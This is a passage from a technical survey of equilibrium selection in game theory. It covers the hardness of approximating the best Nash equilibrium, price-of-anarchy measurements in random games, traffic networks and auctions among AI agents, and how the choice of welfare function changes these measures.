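Road networks with very many drivers and no capacity limits are an easy exception, because all their equilibria cost the same and minimising the convex potential function finds one. With a finite number of drivers, even finding some equilibrium is difficult. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in 2004 that finding a pure equilibrium in a network congestion game is as hard as any problem in PLS, a class of local-search problems with no known general polynomial-time algorithm. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, proved that finding a mixed equilibrium is complete for CLS, even if each road's delay is proportional to its traffic.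 CLS is a smaller class than PLS, but researchers also expect it to have no general polynomial-time algorithm.

### Searching for approximate equilibria

The NP-hardness results concern exact equilibria. The problem becomes easier if each player is allowed to forgo a gain of up to ε from changing strategy, with payoffs scaled between 0 and 1. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta found an algorithm for this version in 2003, based on random sampling.

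Suppose two players have *N* actions each, and take the best exact equilibrium. Draw *k* actions at random from each player's mixed strategy, and let the players choose uniformly from their own samples instead. If *k* is large enough, every action earns nearly the same against the other player's sample as against the original strategy. The probability that a given action's payoff changes by more than ε/2 is at most $2e^{-k\varepsilon^2/2}$. There are 2*N* actions in all, so some sample works for all of them at once if

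$$k > \frac{2 \ln(4N)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

At such a sample, each player's payoff is at most ε/2 below its equilibrium value, and no deviation earns more than ε/2 above that value. So no player can gain more than ε by deviating, and total welfare is within ε of the equilibrium total.

A suitable sample exists, so the algorithm can try all possible samples instead of drawing one from the best equilibrium, which is unknown. This takes time $N^{O(\log N/\varepsilon^2)}$, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Among the samples that are approximate equilibria, the one with the highest welfare is at most ε worse than the best exact equilibrium. The one with the lowest welfare is at most ε better than the worst exact equilibrium, since some sample is within ε of that too.

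The method is mainly of theoretical interest. For *N* = 100 and ε = 0.1, the formula requires samples of 1,199 actions, which gives each player about 10<sup>150</sup> possible samples, compared with only about 10<sup>30</sup> supports per player in support enumeration. Sampling is faster only in much larger games.

The result can also be much better than any exact equilibrium. Take a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 0.9 if both cooperate and 0.1 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 0.95, and the other gets nothing. The only exact equilibrium is mutual defection, with a total payoff of 0.2. With ε = 0.1, mutual cooperation counts as an approximate equilibrium, and the algorithm returns a total of at least 1.8.

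### The planted-clique evidence

Hazan and Krauthgamer's *How hard is it to approximate the best nash equilibrium?* gave the first evidence that no algorithm can do much better. It used the planted clique problem, which is to find a clique, a group of nodes all linked to one another, hidden in a large random network. The network is built by linking each pair of nodes with probability 1/2, then choosing a small group of nodes and adding any missing links between them.

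In a network of $N = 1{,}000{,}000$ nodes, the largest clique that arises by chance has about 40 nodes. Polynomial-time algorithms can find a hidden clique of around $\sqrt{N} = 1{,}000$ nodes. For a hidden clique of 100 nodes, the known methods take time comparable to $N^{\log N}$.

Hazan and Krauthgamer turned the hidden clique problem into a game. Both players pick nodes and earn a high payoff if their nodes are linked, while extra actions let each player punish the other for concentrating on too few nodes. An equilibrium with high welfare therefore requires a large group of nodes with links between nearly all of them, which reveals the clique. For some fixed ε, a polynomial-time algorithm for approximately the best equilibrium would find hidden cliques that no known polynomial-time algorithm can find.

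This evidence is limited because it concerns random networks. Problems that are hard in the worst case are often easy on random inputs, so an efficient algorithm for finding hidden cliques might exist even if harder problems have none.

### From 3-SAT to games

In *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium in n^{o(log n)}-time breaks the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, Braverman, Ko and Weinstein (2014) replaced that assumption with one about the worst-case difficulty of 3-SAT, satisfiability with three literals per clause. Their reduction has four main steps.

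1. A strong form of the PCP theorem turns the formula into constraints that each involve two variables. If the formula is satisfiable, some assignment meets all the constraints. If it isn't, no assignment meets more than a small fraction.
2. A referee picks a constraint at random and asks two cooperating players, who can't communicate, for the values of one variable each. They can always win only if all the constraints can hold together.
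3. The referee then asks each player about a random group of roughly √*n* variables instead, choosing the two groups independently. As with shared birthdays in a group of people, the two groups are still likely to contain a pair of variables with a common constraint.
4. In the final game, each player picks both a group of variables and their values. An additional zero-sum game keeps the players from favouring the easy groups.

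The game has $N = 2^{\tilde O(\sqrt n)}$ actions, where the tilde hides powers of log *n*. If the formula is satisfiable, some equilibrium gives the players an average payoff of 1. If it isn't, every approximate equilibrium gives them an average payoff that is less than 1 by a fixed amount.

Since log *N* is roughly √*n*, the sampling algorithm's time of about $N^{\log N}$ is roughly $2^n$. A much faster algorithm for these games would solve 3-SAT in much less than $2^n$ time. Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. If it holds, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ time for some fixed *c* > 0, so the sampling algorithm is close to the best possible.

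Deligkas and colleagues point out that this proof gives a slightly weaker bound than claimed, with an exponent of $(\log N)^{1-o(1)}$ instead of nearly log *N*. They recover the stronger bound by using a more compact version of the PCP theorem, and extend it to every ε below 1/8. They also prove it for deciding whether some approximate equilibrium has total payoff *at most* a given amount.

Polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee a constant fraction of the best welfare if players tolerate larger errors. Deligkas and colleagues cite a proof by Czumaj, Fasoulakis and Jurdziński that any polynomial-time algorithm for approximate equilibria can be adapted to do this with a slightly larger ε. The best current algorithm for two players has an ε of about 0.31, so the guarantee is possible for any ε above that. But a player could then still gain nearly a third of the whole payoff range by switching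 strategies.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

In October 2026, OpenAI proved that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, explains, the new algorithm solves 3-SAT in time

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

apart from a polynomial factor. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an independent refutation. The lower bounds of Braverman and colleagues and of Deligkas and colleagues therefore no longer follow from their stated assumption.

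The reduction is still correct because it doesn't depend on the hypothesis. A polynomial-time algorithm for the best approximate equilibrium would still solve 3-SAT in time $2^{\tilde O(\sqrt n)}$, which is far faster than the new algorithm. For a formula with a million variables, ignoring constants, the exponent in the new running time is about 967,000, while √*n* log *n* is about 20,000. With more factors of log *n*, the formula would have to be longer to show the difference, but √*n* times any fixed power of log *n* eventually falls far below the new exponent.

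The refutation doesn't provide a faster way to find good equilibria either. The reduction turns formulas into games, so a faster algorithm for games would give a faster one for formulas, but a faster algorithm for formulas wouldn't help with games. As Fortnow notes, the consequences of the hypothesis may still be true even though the hypothesis failed.

A weaker hypothesis is enough to restore the lower bound. Suppose that 3-SAT needs at least $2^{n/(\log n)^c}$ time for some fixed *c*. The new algorithm is compatible with this, since it divides the exponent by less than √(log *n*). In the more compact reduction, log *N* is √*n* times a power of log *n*, so

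$$2^{n/(\log n)^c} \ge N^{\log N/(\log\log N)^{c'}}$$

for some other constant *c*′. The sampling algorithm would then still be close to the best possible, because the original bound already allowed for factors of this size. This conclusion is a deduction from the size of the games, not a result that either group stated. It is also less secure than the old bound seemed to be, because a further improvement in 3-SAT algorithms could refute the weaker hypothesis as well.

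The planted-clique evidence does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it is unaffected. *Sum-of-Squares meets Nash* gives a lower bound that needs no unproved assumption, but it covers only enumerative algorithms, which work through a list of candidate strategies, as the sampling algorithm does.

Rubinstein showed that, for some small ε, finding *any* approximate equilibrium, whatever its welfare, takes about as long as the sampling algorithm. The result relies on the usual assumption for this problem, the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. Under the same assumption, finding the best approximate equilibrium must take at least as long for that ε. Golowich (2026) showed in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* that the factor of 1/ε² in the sampling algorithm's exponent is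 also nearly optimal as ε shrinks, if a second conjecture, PCP for PPAD, also holds.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the October 3-SAT algorithms don't directly contradict the hypothesis for PPAD. The algorithms reduce the exponent only by powers of log *n*, which the hypothesis already allows. They also cite OpenAI's proof of the PCP for PPAD conjecture. Assuming the remaining hypothesis, they show that every fixed tolerance below 1 becomes hard to achieve once the game has enough players. Current polynomial-time algorithms achieve a tolerance ε of about 0.31 for two players and 1/2 for three.

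## How far apart the best and worst equilibria lie in random games, large games and measured systems

Worst-case bounds often come from games constructed to have bad equilibria, so they are weak evidence of how far apart the best and worst equilibria usually are. Researchers have looked for more typical gaps in games with random payoffs, games with very many players, and data from real systems.

### Random payoffs without ties

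*Efficiency of Equilibria in Games with Random Payoffs* (Quattropani and Scarsini, 2020) studies games with *n* players who have two strategies each, where each player's payoff at each profile is an independent draw from the same distribution. It compares the average payoff per player at the optimum, the best pure equilibrium and the worst pure equilibrium as *n* grows.

If the distribution is continuous, two payoffs never tie. At a given profile, each player then prefers their current strategy with probability 1/2, so the profile is an equilibrium with probability $2^{-n}$. There are $2^n$ profiles, so a game has one pure equilibrium on average. When *n* is large, about 37 per cent of games have none, 37 per cent have exactly one and 26 per cent have more.

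Quattropani and Scarsini proved that all the pure equilibria of a large random game without ties have nearly the same average payoff. At an equilibrium, each player gets the larger of two independent draws, and the average over many players is close to the expected value of that larger draw, which is 2/3 if payoffs are uniform between 0 and 1.

The optimum is higher because it is the best of $2^n$ averages. The probability that the average of *n* draws reaches a level *x* above its expected value shrinks roughly like $e^{-I(x)n}$, where the rate *I*(*x*) depends on the distribution and increases with *x*. Some profile will probably reach *x* if $2^n e^{-I(x)n}$ is large, so the optimum is near the *x* where *I*(*x*) = ln 2. For uniform payoffs this is about 0.815. The price of anarchy and the price of stability are then both about 0.815 ÷ 0.667 = 1.22. Nearly all of the loss comes from incentives,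 since choosing a different equilibrium would gain almost nothing.

### Ties and the spread between equilibria

The result changes if payoffs can tie. Let α be the probability that two independent payoffs are equal. The probability that a player has no reason to switch is then (1 + α)/2, so the expected number of equilibria is $(1+\alpha)^n$. Almost all of them still have about the same average payoff, but there are so many that a few are much better or much worse.

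Suppose every payoff is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so that α = 1/2. Take a profile at which *k* players get 1 and the others get 0. The players with 1 can't gain by switching. Each player with 0 has no reason to switch if the other strategy also pays 0, which has probability 1/2. The expected number of equilibria at which exactly *k* players get 1 is therefore

$$2^n \cdot \binom{n}{k} 2^{-n} \cdot 2^{-(n-k)} = \binom{n}{k}\, 2^{-(n-k)} .$$

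For 20 players, the total is $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,325 equilibria:

| Players who get 1 | Expected number of equilibria |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1 |
| 19 | 10 |
| 14 | 606 |
| 13 | 606 |
| 6 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.07 |

Most equilibria give 1 to about two-thirds of the players. The worst one probably gives it to five or six.

For large *n*, the expected number of equilibria at which a fraction *x* of the players get 1 is roughly

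$$2^{\,n\,(h(x) - (1-x))}, \qquad h(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x).$$

The exponent is highest at *x* = 2/3, the typical value. It falls to zero at *x* = 1 and at *x* ≈ 0.227, where *h*(*x*) = 1 − *x*. Below *x* ≈ 0.227, the expected number of equilibria shrinks exponentially, so there are probably none.

Where the expected number of such equilibria is exponentially large, the actual number is nearly always close to it. Quattropani and Scarsini show this by looking at pairs of profiles. Whether one profile is an equilibrium is independent of whether another is, unless the two differ in only one player's strategy, and each profile has only *n* such neighbours among $2^n$. This rules out the possibility that a few games have a huge number of these equilibria and the rest have none.

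In almost every large game with payoffs of 0 and 1, the average payoff is therefore close to 1 at both the optimum and the best equilibrium, and about 0.227 at the worst equilibrium. The price of stability is about 1 and the price of anarchy is about 4.40. For an equilibrium picked at random, the ratio of the optimal payoff to the equilibrium payoff is about 1.5, much closer to the price of stability than to the price of anarchy.

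The gap is even wider when good payoffs are rarer. If each payoff is 1 with probability 1/4, the expected number of equilibria where every player gets 0 is $(9/8)^n$. The worst equilibrium average is then 0, and the price of anarchy is infinite. The same formulas give about 0.811 for the optimum and 0.786 for the best equilibrium, so the price of stability is only 1.03. Quattropani and Scarsini show that the worst average is 0 whenever the probability of a 1 is below about 0.293.

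These wide gaps depend on exact ties. If we add a tiny random amount to each payoff of 0 or 1 in the equal-probability case, no two payoffs tie and the theorem for continuous distributions applies. All remaining equilibria have an average payoff of about 3/4, the expected value of the larger of two draws, and both prices are about 1.33. The added amounts remove nearly all of the $1.5^n$ equilibria, and they remove bad ones more often because every player who gets 0 at an equilibrium is indifferent between two strategies. But if players ignore gains that small, the old equilibria remain as approximate equilibria, and the gap between the best and the worst remains too.

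Independent payoffs are also a poor model of most real interactions. In traffic, for example, the delays of drivers on the same road are closely related. Random games show that the gap between the best and worst equilibria can be large without a carefully constructed example, but they don't show how large it is in games with more structure.

### Many small drivers

For road traffic with affine delays, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 with a continuum of drivers and can reach 5/2 with a finite number. In *The Price of Anarchy in Large Games*, Feldman, Immorlica and colleagues (2015) showed how the bound falls from 5/2 to 4/3 as each driver becomes a smaller part of the traffic.

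Suppose each of *n* drivers is a fraction 1/*n* of the traffic, and road *e* takes $a_e x + b_e$ when a fraction *x* of the drivers use it. Let $x_e$ be the traffic at an equilibrium *s* and $x^*_e$ the traffic at the optimum *s*\*. A driver who switches to their optimal route adds at most 1/*n* to the traffic on each road. If *C* is the average delay, the equilibrium condition gives

$$C(s) \le \sum_e x^*_e\Big(a_e\big(x_e + \tfrac1n\big) + b_e\Big).$$

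As in the proof of the 4/3 theorem, $x^*_e x_e \le (x^*_e)^2 + x_e^2/4$, so

$$C(s) \le \frac43\Big(C(s^*) + \frac1n \sum_e a_e x^*_e\Big).$$

The last term measures how much drivers slow themselves down by switching. It shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, so the bound approaches 4/3 if the network stays the same and the optimal delay isn't close to zero.

The three-player game that reaches 5/2 shows why the number of drivers matters. Its bad outcome is an equilibrium only because a player who switched would add 1 to the delay on each of two roads, raising their combined delay from 3 to 5, which equals the player's current delay. If two drivers, each half as large, replace each player, a driver who switches adds only 1/2 to each road and has a delay of 4, so the bad equilibrium disappears.

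Adding drivers does not by itself lower the price of anarchy. A thousand separate copies of the three-player game have 3,000 drivers and 6,000 roads, but the price of anarchy is still 5/2 because each driver is still a large part of the traffic on the roads they use.

Lacker and Ramanan (2017), in *Rare Nash Equilibria and the Price of Anarchy in Large Static Games*, kept the roads and delay functions fixed and drew each driver's starting point and destination at random. They proved that, with linear delays, the probability that the price of anarchy exceeds 4/3 by any fixed margin falls faster than exponentially in the number of drivers. A large game can have a high ratio only if its mix of trips is close to one that would have a high ratio with a continuum of drivers. Unusual mixes are exponentially unlikely, and the probability falls faster still here because, with linear delays and a continuum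 of drivers, no mix has a ratio above 4/3. Under the conditions for the inequality above, ratios that exceed 4/3 by a fixed margin are impossible once *n* is large enough.

Lacker and Ramanan's method also covers other continuous cost functions and shows how quickly the probability of a given ratio falls. Suppose the usual mix of trips in a network would give a ratio of 1.1 with a continuum of drivers, and only a very different mix would give 1.3. The probability that *n* random drivers produce a ratio of 1.3 falls exponentially as *n* grows, at a rate that depends on how different the two mixes are.

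The gap between the best and worst equilibria closes as well. Kesselheim's four-driver version of Pigou's example has the same two types of pure equilibrium with any number of drivers, if the constant road takes as long as the variable road does when everyone uses it:

| Drivers | Price of stability | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.083 | 1.333 |
| 10 | 1.213 | 1.333 |
| 100 | 1.320 | 1.333 |
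| 1,000 | 1.332 | 1.333 |

The equilibria differ only in what one indifferent driver does, and this matters less as the number of drivers grows. In this example, the best equilibrium gets worse while the worst stays the same. More generally, for a fixed road network, the costs of both approach the continuum equilibrium cost, which is the same for all continuum equilibria.

This doesn't happen in all large games. In cost-sharing games, players want to do what the others do, so the gap can keep growing with the number of players.

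### When a large auction is still inefficient

Feldman and colleagues also describe an auction whose inefficiency doesn't disappear as it grows. A seller has *k* identical items for *k* bidders, and each bidder wants up to two. Each bidder's values come from two random draws between 2 and 3, with the larger for the first item and the smaller for the second. The *k* highest bids win, and the winners all pay the highest losing bid.

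In one equilibrium, all bidders bid their true value for the first item and nothing for the second, and everyone gets one item for free. To win a second item, a bidder would have to outbid someone whose bid is at least 2, which would raise the price of both items to at least 2. The bidder would then pay at least 4 more for an item worth at most 3. The average value per item is about 2.67, compared with about 2.75 in the optimal allocation. The ratio of optimal to equilibrium value is about 1.03 however large the auction is.

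A little uncertainty about who will show up removes this loss. If each bidder fails to arrive with some fixed probability, a single bidder's bids rarely determine the price, and bidders lose little by treating the price as given. Feldman and colleagues prove that even the worst equilibrium's shortfall from full efficiency then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The result also holds when several kinds of goods are sold in simultaneous auctions, even if a bidder's value for one good depends on what else they win.

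### First-price auctions

In a first-price auction for one item, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each bidder knows their own value for the item but only the probability distributions of the others' values. An equilibrium is a set of bidding rules in which no bidder can raise their expected profit by bidding differently. Welfare is the winner's value, since the payment only moves money from the winner to the seller.

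Bidders bid less than their true values to make a profit. If everyone's value has the same distribution, the bidder with the highest value still wins and no welfare is lost. Otherwise, a strong bidder may lower their bid too much and lose to a weaker one.

Suppose the first bidder's value is always 1 and the second's is uniform between 0 and 1. At equilibrium, the second bidder bids 1 − 1/(4*v*) if their value *v* is above 1/2, and the first bidder chooses a random bid *b* between 0.5 and 0.75. The first bidder wins with probability 1/(4(1 − *b*)) and earns 1 − *b* from winning, so every bid in this range has the same expected profit of 1/4. The second bidder wins about a quarter of the time, although the item is worth less to them. Average welfare is therefore 3.7 per cent below the optimum, so the ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare is 1.04.

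*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) reviews the proven worst-case bounds. Every equilibrium of a first-price auction gets at least 1 − 1/*e* of the optimal welfare, or about 63 per cent, even if the bidders' values are correlated. If the values are independent, Jin and Lu proved that the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/*e*², or about 86.5 per cent, and that no higher guarantee is possible. The price of anarchy is therefore about 1.58 in the first case and 1.16 in the second. Jin and Lu also showed that the bounds are tight even for the *best* equilibrium, so the worst-case price of stability is no lower than the price of anarchy.

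### Auctions among AI agents

Trivedi and colleagues ask whether auctions among AI agents avoid these worst cases. In the markets they study, agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. An agent's value is the reward it expects for its answer minus the cost of producing it.

Their main result concerns competition between the strongest bidders. Suppose at least two bidders always have values of at least α times the expected highest value. Competition between them keeps the winning bid, and therefore the winner's value, at or above that floor. The usual guarantee of 1 − 1/*e* applies to the welfare above the floor, so the auction gets at least

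$$\Big(1 - \frac1e\Big) + \frac{\alpha}{e}$$

of the optimal welfare. With α = 0.5 this is about 82 per cent. It exceeds the 86.5 per cent for independent values once α is above 1 − 1/*e*, or about 0.63, and it doesn't require independence.

The guarantee is much weaker if competition sometimes fails. If a given number of bidders reach 90 per cent of the expected highest value on only nine prompts out of ten, the guarantee is 63 per cent with two such bidders, 74 per cent with four and 84 per cent with sixteen. A platform can strengthen the guarantee by entering its own model that openly bids its true value. That model only needs to be good on average.

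Trivedi and colleagues tested this on a dataset with more than 30,000 prompts and the scored answers of 110 language models. They estimated each model's value from its size and its accuracy on similar prompts, then computed approximate equilibria instead of having the models choose bids. To look for bad equilibria, they repeated the computation with each bidder choosing the bid that was worst for welfare among those that lowered its own profit by at most 5 per cent.

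With all 110 models, welfare was 99.2 per cent of the optimum at the typical equilibrium and 98.8 per cent at the adversarial one, while the paper's theorem guarantees only 79.9 per cent for this market. The ratios of optimal to equilibrium welfare are 1.008 and 1.012, so choosing a different equilibrium would matter very little. However, the adversarial search may have missed the worst equilibrium, and because it allows small sacrifices, its result may not be an exact equilibrium.

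Small markets can do worse. With one strong general model and three weaker ones, the adversarial equilibrium lost 5.1 per cent of the optimal welfare. Replacing one weak model with a second strong one reduced the loss to 0.8 per cent. Among random groups of models with the weakest competition, welfare in the worst 0.1 per cent fell to about 82 per cent of the optimum. This is below Jin and Lu's guarantee, but that guarantee doesn't cover correlated values.

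### Road traffic in simulations of real cities

Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, combined real street maps with simulated traffic. Their Boston network has 88 intersections and 246 one-way road segments. They estimated each road's capacity from its number of lanes and assumed that its travel time is

$$\text{time on an empty road} \times \left[1 + 0.2\left(\frac{\text{traffic}}{\text{capacity}}\right)^{10}\right].$$

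They then sent all the traffic from Harvard Square to Boston Common and computed the equilibrium and the optimum for different amounts of traffic. The ratio peaked at about 1.30 with 10,000 vehicles an hour. For one trip each in London and New York, the peaks were 1.24 and 1.28. The worst case for polynomials of degree ten is about 3.5, far above all three peaks.

The ratio depends on how much traffic there is. In Pigou's example, suppose the variable road takes *x* hours when it carries *x* units of traffic. If total traffic is half a unit or less, everyone takes the variable road both at equilibrium and at the optimum, so the ratio is 1. It rises to 4/3 with one unit, then falls to 1.14 with two and 1.03 with ten, because in heavy traffic most drivers have to take the slow road whatever a planner does. A ratio near 1 can therefore occur when roads are nearly empty or heavily congested.

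According to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019), Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues explained why the price of anarchy often approaches 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic. But *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) gives a simple network of parallel roads in which the price of anarchy stays above a fixed value greater than 1 at every level of traffic.

### Road traffic in measured data

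Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, started from measured speeds instead of assumed trips. They used speeds for every minute of 2012 on more than 13,000 road segments in eastern Massachusetts to infer how much traffic each road carried. They then assumed that drivers were at equilibrium and looked for the delay function and the mix of trips that best explained this traffic. They used both to compute the total travel time at the equilibrium and at the optimum. Later researchers reported an average ratio of about 1.5 from this project. The figure depends on the equilibrium assumption, because the method uses it to estimate how sensitive delays are to traffic.

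In *Routing Games in the Wild*, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) tracked the morning trips of 15,875 students in Singapore, who carried sensors that recorded their location every 13 seconds for up to four days. The researchers compared each trip's actual time with an estimate from Google's route planner of how long it would take without congestion, rather than computing the optimum. No plan can beat these uncongested times, so the ratio of actual to uncongested time is an upper limit on how far actual travel times were from the optimum.

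The limit was 1.34 for all students, 1.18 for those on public transport and 1.86 for those in cars. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017), an earlier version of the study, estimated a range of 1.11 to 1.22, so the result is sensitive to the method. The figure for cars includes congestion that no planner could prevent, so the true ratio for drivers could be anywhere from 1 to 1.86.

The study also checked whether the students were at equilibrium. Among those who always used the same means of transport, about 94 per cent took the same route every day. The study then grouped students who lived near each other, left at a similar time, used the same type of transport and went to the same school. Apart from the fastest student in each group, students took about 6 minutes longer on average than the fastest. The average trip took about 29 minutes. Many students could apparently have saved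 time, though they may have had other reasons for their choice of route.

All these traffic ratios use travel time as the cost. Shilov, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Invariant Price of Anarchy* that rescaling or shifting the costs can change the ratio even when the equilibrium and the optimum stay the same.

### Which measurements can separate the best equilibrium from the worst

| Study | System | Ratio | Equilibria covered |
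|---|---|---|---|
| Youn and colleagues | Simulated traffic in three cities | 1.24 to 1.30 at the peak | The only one in the model |
| Zhang and colleagues | Highways in Massachusetts | About 1.5 on average | The only one in the model |
| Monnot and colleagues | School trips in Singapore | At most 1.34 | None computed, only actual behaviour |
| Trivedi and colleagues | Simulated auctions among 110 AI models | 1.008 and 1.012 | A typical one and an adversarial one |

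None of the traffic studies can separate the best equilibrium from the worst. The models for the three cities and for Massachusetts assume that travel time on every road rises with its traffic and that each driver is a negligible part of the total. They therefore have only one equilibrium, and each ratio is both a price of anarchy and a price of stability. The Singapore data cover only how one group of travellers behaved, so they cannot show what would have happened if those travellers had settled into different habits.

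Traffic researchers could find a gap between the best and worst equilibria only by studying a system that may have several equilibria with different costs, such as a network where some roads fill up completely. They would also have to compute more than one equilibrium or observe similar networks that had settled into different patterns. The auction study computed two equilibria, but in a market where strong competition meant they could differ only slightly.

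## How the choice of welfare function changes both measures

Two analysts can agree on how everyone will play a game and still report very different prices of anarchy, because the rules of the game determine its equilibria but not what counts as welfare.

### Changing the units

Suppose each player in the three-action game also gets a fee of 10 for taking part. Nobody's incentives change, so the equilibria stay the same. But the total payoffs at the two pure equilibria rise from 8 and 2 to 28 and 22, and the optimum rises from 10 to 30. The price of anarchy falls from 5 to 30/22, or about 1.36, and the price of stability falls from 1.25 to about 1.07. At the worse equilibrium, the players still get 8 less in total than at the optimum.

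Shilov and colleagues point out that the same thing happens in traffic models if every driver must take an access road before choosing a route. If the access road takes an hour, the average trip in Pigou's example takes 2 hours at equilibrium and 1.75 hours at the optimum. The ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.14, although the average trip is still 15 minutes longer than at the optimum. An analyst can therefore make a city's traffic look more efficient by counting more of each trip.

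Rescaling one player's payoffs can change which equilibrium is best. Suppose one equilibrium gives two players 3 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 2. The first has the higher total, by 4 to 3. If we multiply the second player's payoffs by 10, the totals become 13 and 21, and the second equilibrium is now better. We can't tell which version is right by observing how people play, because in standard expected-utility theory a player's choices between gambles determine their payoffs only up to a choice of zero and unit.

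The optimal outcome can also change. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, give an example with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect, while a player who defects alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. The price of anarchy is 6/4 = 1.5. If we triple the first player's payoffs, the highest total moves from mutual cooperation to the outcome where only the first player defects. That total is 13 and the equilibrium total is 8, so the price of anarchy becomes 13/8, or about 1.63.

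Piliouras and colleagues make a related objection about amounts that depend only on what the other players do, like the deduction in the stag hunt. Adding such amounts to players' costs doesn't change how they play, but it can raise even the average price of anarchy without limit. This objection seems weaker than the one about units, because such an amount can describe a real effect, such as smoke from a neighbour's factory, and a measure of welfare ought to respond to it.

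### Ratios, differences and normalised measures

Reporting the difference between the optimum and the equilibrium total avoids the problem with added constants. The constants cancel, so the loss in Pigou's example is 15 minutes per driver with or without the access road. But a difference depends on the unit, so a loss of 15 minutes is hard to compare with a loss of 8 points in another game.

A normalised measure uses two reference points instead of one:

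$$\frac{\text{equilibrium} - \text{reference}}{\text{optimum} - \text{reference}}$$

If the lower reference point is the lowest total of any profile, the pure equilibria of the three-action game score 0.2 and 0.8. Adding 10 to every payoff doesn't change these scores. For example, the worse equilibrium still scores (22 − 20)/(30 − 20) = 0.2.

This measure's weakness is that an irrelevant option can change the reference point. Suppose the row player gets an extra action that gives both players −45. The row player would never use it, but the lowest total is now −90, and the scores rise to 0.92 and 0.98.

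For traffic, Shilov and colleagues measure how far each traveller's cost falls below the cost at which they would give up the trip, and compare this saving at the optimum and at equilibrium. If Pigou's drivers would travel for at most 1.5 hours, they save an average of 0.75 hours at the optimum and 0.5 hours at equilibrium, a ratio of 1.5. If they would travel for up to 5 hours, the ratio is only 1.06. Adding the time spent on the access road to both the trip and the limit doesn't change the ratio, but someone has to estimate the limit.

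These measures all add payoffs together, so changing only one player's units can change them. Multiplying the players' gains over a reference outcome avoids this problem. If one player's payoffs are multiplied by 10, the product is also multiplied by 10 at every profile, so all ratios stay the same. In the example with two equilibria, with gains measured from zero, the products are 3 and 2 before the change and 30 and 20 after it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the ratio of the products is 9/4 in both versions.

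| Measure | Add a constant to a player's payoffs | Multiply everyone's payoffs by the same factor | Multiply one player's payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of totals | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Difference between totals | Same | Changes with the unit | Changes |
| Normalised total | Same | Same | Changes |
| Ratio of products of gains | Same | Same | Same |

The table assumes that the reference outcome stays the same and that its payoffs change along with all the others.

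Shilov, Nax and Bolognani cite classical results showing that, under a few standard conditions, only products of the players' payoffs (possibly with different weights for different players) rank outcomes the same way when each player's units change separately. They also adapt the smoothness method to these products. For a class of games in which each player picks one resource and payoffs follow a power law of degree *p*, they prove a bound of $2^p$ on the price of anarchy, which also covers coarse correlated equilibria.

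But the product isn't ethically neutral. It treats raising one player's gain from 1 to 2 as equal to raising another's from 100 to 200, because both double. The sum is a better choice for people who think a given amount of money or time matters equally whoever gets it, though it requires comparing players' gains directly.

### The sum and the worst-off player

If players' gains have a common unit, the sum and the product belong to a family of welfare functions that differ in how heavily they penalize inequality. The sum is at one extreme, and at the other, welfare depends only on the smallest gain. *D3C* (2020) defines an egalitarian price of anarchy of this kind for costs, as the largest individual cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the minimum, over all profiles, of the largest individual cost. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's original measure was similar, since it used the load on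 the busiest link.

Ranking equilibria by the players' total payoff can give the opposite order from ranking them by the payoff of the worst-off player. If one equilibrium gives two players 3 each and another gives them 1 and 9, the second has the higher total but the first is better for the worst-off player.

The choice of welfare function can also determine whether there is any loss at all. In the game with two automated cars, the price of anarchy for the sum of payoffs is 4/3, because in equilibrium both cars take the motorway and get 3 each, whereas splitting up would give them 6 and 2. If welfare is the payoff of the worst-off car, the price of anarchy over pure profiles is 1, because no other pure profile gives both cars at least 3.

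Randomising can't raise the highest possible sum, but it can help the worst-off player. If a coin toss decides which car gets the motorway, each has an expected payoff of 4, and the ratio is 4/3 again. If the cars have to randomise independently, they do best by each taking the motorway with probability 0.8, which gives each an expected payoff of 3.2 and a ratio of 1.07. Both ratios assume that we judge welfare by expected payoffs, since one car still gets only 2 after the coin toss.

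In some mechanisms, the choice between the two functions hardly affects the worst case. *Online Fair Division* (2015) studies how a food bank can allocate donations as they arrive. For one simple mechanism with *k* recipients, the price of anarchy is exactly *k* when welfare is measured by the worst-off recipient and can come arbitrarily close to *k* when it is measured by the sum. Switching functions doesn't necessarily make computation easier. Gutierrez and colleagues found that, when players care about their long-run average payoff, computing outcomes that meet a welfare requirement is PSPACE-complete or NP-complete for both functions, depending on how one specifies the system's required behaviour.

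### When agents play for someone else

So far, the payoffs that determine behaviour have also measured welfare. Sourbut and colleagues separate the two in what they call delegation games, where AI agents make the choices and each agent acts for one human principal. The agents' payoffs determine how they play, and the principals have their own payoffs for the same outcomes. In the example with two cars, the principals are the passengers:

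| First car | Second car | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Motorway | Coast | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
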